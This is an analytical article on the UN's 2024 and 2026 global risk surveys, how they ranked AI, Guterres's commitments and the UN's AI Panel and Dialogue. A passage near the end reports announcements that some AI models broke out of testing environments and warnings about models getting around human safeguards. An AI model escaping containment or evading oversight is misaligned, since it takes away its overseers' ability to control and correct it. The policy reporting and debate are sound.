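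蕃新聞 also described the 36 per cent of respondents who expected large-scale war within a year as experts predicting a world war. The UN's 2024 definition includes wars within a single country, and the UN asked respondents when war would do significant harm to a large portion of humanity. Someone thinking of food shortages caused by a regional war could have given the same answer.

Comparing the percentages across years is risky too. In 2024, 34 per cent expected war to do such harm in one to seven years, and in 2026, 76 per cent expected it within seven years. The 34 per cent leaves out everyone who thought war was already doing that harm, so the figures don't show that concern more than doubled. The same problem would arise in comparing AI's 42 per cent from 2024 with a 2026 figure for harm "within seven years".

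War ranked 23rd for preparedness in 2026 and AI ranked 24th, according to 蕃新聞. So respondents thought institutions were slightly less ready for AI than for a large-scale war. Only four risks on the list ranked lower than AI. A headline calling AI the world's fifth-biggest risk would repeat the mistake about war by confusing preparedness with the size of the risk.

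## What the UN did after each report

At the end of the first report, Guterres made three commitments, none of them about AI. He said he would immediately create a task team on risks in the "information ecosystem", finish procedures for responding to "complex global shocks" by December 2025, and publish a second report by December 2026.

### Did Guterres keep his promises?

Guterres asked the task team to concentrate on how false information affects the UN's own work, a narrower job than its name suggests. That would clearly include rumours that turn a town against UN peacekeepers, but might not include a fake video that swings a national election. The key findings that the UN published with the second report do not mention the team, and neither do the accounts by Xinhua, allAfrica and Hürriyet Daily News, so it is unconfirmed whether Guterres created it.

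The procedures for global shocks come from the Pact for the Future, a list of 56 actions that member states adopted at the Summit of the Future in September 2024. In Action 54, they pledged to strengthen the international response to complex global shocks, meaning events that severely disrupt a large share of the world's countries and people and damage several sectors at once. COVID-19, for example, was a health emergency that also closed schools, borders and factories. Guterres promised "standard operating procedures" for the UN system, which are more modest than the Emergency Platform he had proposed in 2021. They can settle how UN bodies work together in a crisis but can't oblige governments or companies to join in. A sufficiently disruptive AI disaster would presumably count as a global shock, so this commitment may matter more for AI than the other two. The deadline passed in December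 2025, and the same sources do not show whether the UN met it.

The second report came out more than three months early. Guterres had intended it to track changes in perception and "provide updates on global risk mitigation progress", but the key findings cover only changes in perception. The nearest thing to a progress update is Guterres's remark in the foreword, quoted by allAfrica, that the institutions expected to respond "are seen as less able to act", which is also a perception. An account of progress would have to describe what governments and UN agencies had done about each risk since 2024.

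Guterres made a specific commitment on only one of the 11 Global Vulnerabilities in the first report, misinformation. He may have left out AI because member states had already agreed on separate UN bodies for it. He also promised only what his own staff could carry out, and they cannot regulate AI.

### What respondents thought would help

In 2024, respondents chose joint action by several governments 2,802 times across all 28 risks, compared with 1,577 times for the next most popular option. The UN described this preference as overwhelming. Joint government action made up only 28 per cent of all choices, but respondents could pick more than one form of action per risk. Each of the 1,111 respondents assessed at most five risks in this part of the survey, so they chose joint government action in at least half of their assessments.

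Respondents thought joint government action would work especially well against large-scale war, geopolitical tensions and weapons of mass destruction. For supply chain collapse and economic stagnation, they saw more promise in governments working with companies. The UN did not publish which approach respondents preferred for AI, which shares features with both groups of risks. Private companies build the leading AI systems, just as they run most supply chains, but a country that restrains its own companies may worry about falling behind its rivals, as in an arms race.

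Joint action between governments ranked first again in 2026. This is partly because the UN asked people who have chosen to work with a multilateral institution, and they are likely to believe in multilateral solutions.

### What stood in the way

Respondents also chose the main barriers to managing each risk. In 2024 they most often chose weak governance or coordination (1,568), lack of political consensus (1,388) and lack of trust and accountability (1,026). Wrong priorities, inadequate data, and resistance from the public, politicians or companies came next. According to allAfrica, the main barriers in 2026 were the same six.

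Respondents wanted governments to act together and thought the main obstacle was that governments coordinate badly and disagree. These answers give governments little guidance on which disagreement to settle first, or how.

Inadequate funding ranked seventh in 2024, chosen 640 times, yet 86 per cent of respondents in 2026 said that funding for reducing risks was insufficient. These results are compatible, because someone can think that a risk needs more money and still regard political disagreement as the bigger problem. According to allAfrica, the second report singled out natural hazards and the collapse of multilateral institutions as especially underfunded risks.

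The first report does not break down the barriers for AI. For the second report, the published key findings and the news accounts describe barriers only for all risks together. The best clue to AI's barriers is the first report's breakdown for misinformation, which overlaps with AI. The main barriers to addressing misinformation were gaps in data, accountability and communication, whereas lack of consensus was a particularly strong barrier for war and inequality. AI's barriers might resemble those for misinformation, because respondents gave institutions a low score for identifying AI's harms, or equally those for war, given the rivalry between the countries that develop AI.

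The UN's key findings for the second report contain no new commitments, on AI or on anything else.

### The UN's other work on AI

UN member states agreed to create two new AI bodies in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted with the Pact for the Future in September 2024. The first risk report came out more than nine months later, so it cannot have been the original reason for either body. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025 through Resolution 79/325.

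The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individual experts, not as representatives of their governments. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and summarise it every year without telling governments which policies to adopt. The Panel's first assessment, its *Preliminary Report*, came out at the start of July 2026. dpa-AFX covered it under the headline *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* (2026). The second risk survey had closed in April, so the Panel's findings could not have influenced the respondents.

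The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss how to govern AI. The General Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. The Dialogue gives countries without large AI companies a voice, but it cannot make binding rules. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* argues that a system would lack credibility if no one had leverage over major AI companies that declined to take part or comply. Joint action by governments, the most favoured remedy in the risk survey, has the same weakness unless those governments are also willing to regulate the companies.

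Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for urgent action on 14 September 2026, the day before the second report. CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) describes the appeal as a letter to countries and AI developers. Türk wrote that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient" to deal with existing harms or to stop advanced autonomous models from getting around human safeguards, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). Katanich's *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) reports that a week earlier he had told the UN Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity" and called for global safeguards, independent checks and agreed limits.

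Global Issues connects Türk's letter to the resignation six days earlier of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Coxon warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The letter also followed announcements by Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI that some of their models had broken out of testing environments.

Guterres relied on similar evidence at his press conference on 16 September, one day after publishing the risk report. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he pointed to the growing number of AI developers "sounding the alarm", but it does not mention the survey. He also argued that isolated voluntary pauses in AI development would not work, because nobody could verify them and companies would apply them unevenly.

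On 23 November Guterres went further and called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems (the most advanced ones), common ways to evaluate and verify their risks, and the safeguards those risks require, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted independent overseers to check the results, and AI companies to be accountable in the way that makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology already are. He also repeated his call for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control.

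Guterres named the Panel and the Dialogue as the means of building this cooperation. None of these accounts of his and Türk's appeals cites the risk report as a reason for acting. The report may still have influenced officials who read it. But when Guterres spoke to the press about the same subject one day after the UN reported a sharp rise in concern about AI, he reportedly drew on the warnings of AI developers, not on the survey.

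### Does the UN need both a panel and a survey?

The Panel's experts assess what research shows about AI, whereas the risk report uses a survey in which respondents compare AI with 27 other risks. Most of the respondents are not AI specialists.

This difference is the argument for keeping both the survey and the Panel. A government with limited money may have to choose between preparing for pandemics and overseeing AI, and a panel that studies only AI cannot compare the two. The survey also shows whether scientific findings reach the people who act on them. If the Panel found strong evidence that AI systems could soon escape human control, but officials still ranked AI in the middle of the list, the UN would know that it needed to persuade officials as well as study the risk. Opinions about preparedness are also useful, because governments are unlikely to bring a crisis to an institution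 they consider incapable.

However, the UN built its AI bodies without the survey, and the survey led to no commitment on AI. Governments can also state their worries about AI in the Dialogue, in more detail than a score from 1 to 7 allows. The WEF already publishes an annual perception survey that asks about AI separately from other technologies. These objections are convincing for decisions about AI in particular. A regulator choosing which safety tests to require would learn far more from the Panel than from AI's rank on a list.

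The survey's comparison between fields is still worth having if it costs little. The survey would be more useful for AI if the UN asked separately about the harms the Panel assesses and published governments' answers apart from other respondents'. Officials could then see where their colleagues' views differ from the evidence.

### Who decides on a third report

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. He started the report on his own authority, so the next Secretary-General can presumably continue or drop it. The General Assembly could request another edition, which would make the report harder to drop. In the first report, Guterres promised a second by a fixed date, but the UN's key findings for the second include no promise of a third, and it is not known whether his successor wants one.

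Money may influence whether the series continues. The General Assembly cut the UN's regular budget for 2026 to about $3.45 billion, roughly 7 per cent less than in 2025. A new Secretary-General looking for savings could easily drop a publication that no member state has required. But five governments paid for the first report, and a similar group of donors could keep the series going with little money from the regular budget.

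If the next Secretary-General keeps to the two-year interval, the third survey would run in early 2028. By then Guterres's deadline for a global AI framework would have passed, and respondents could judge whether it had left institutions better prepared.
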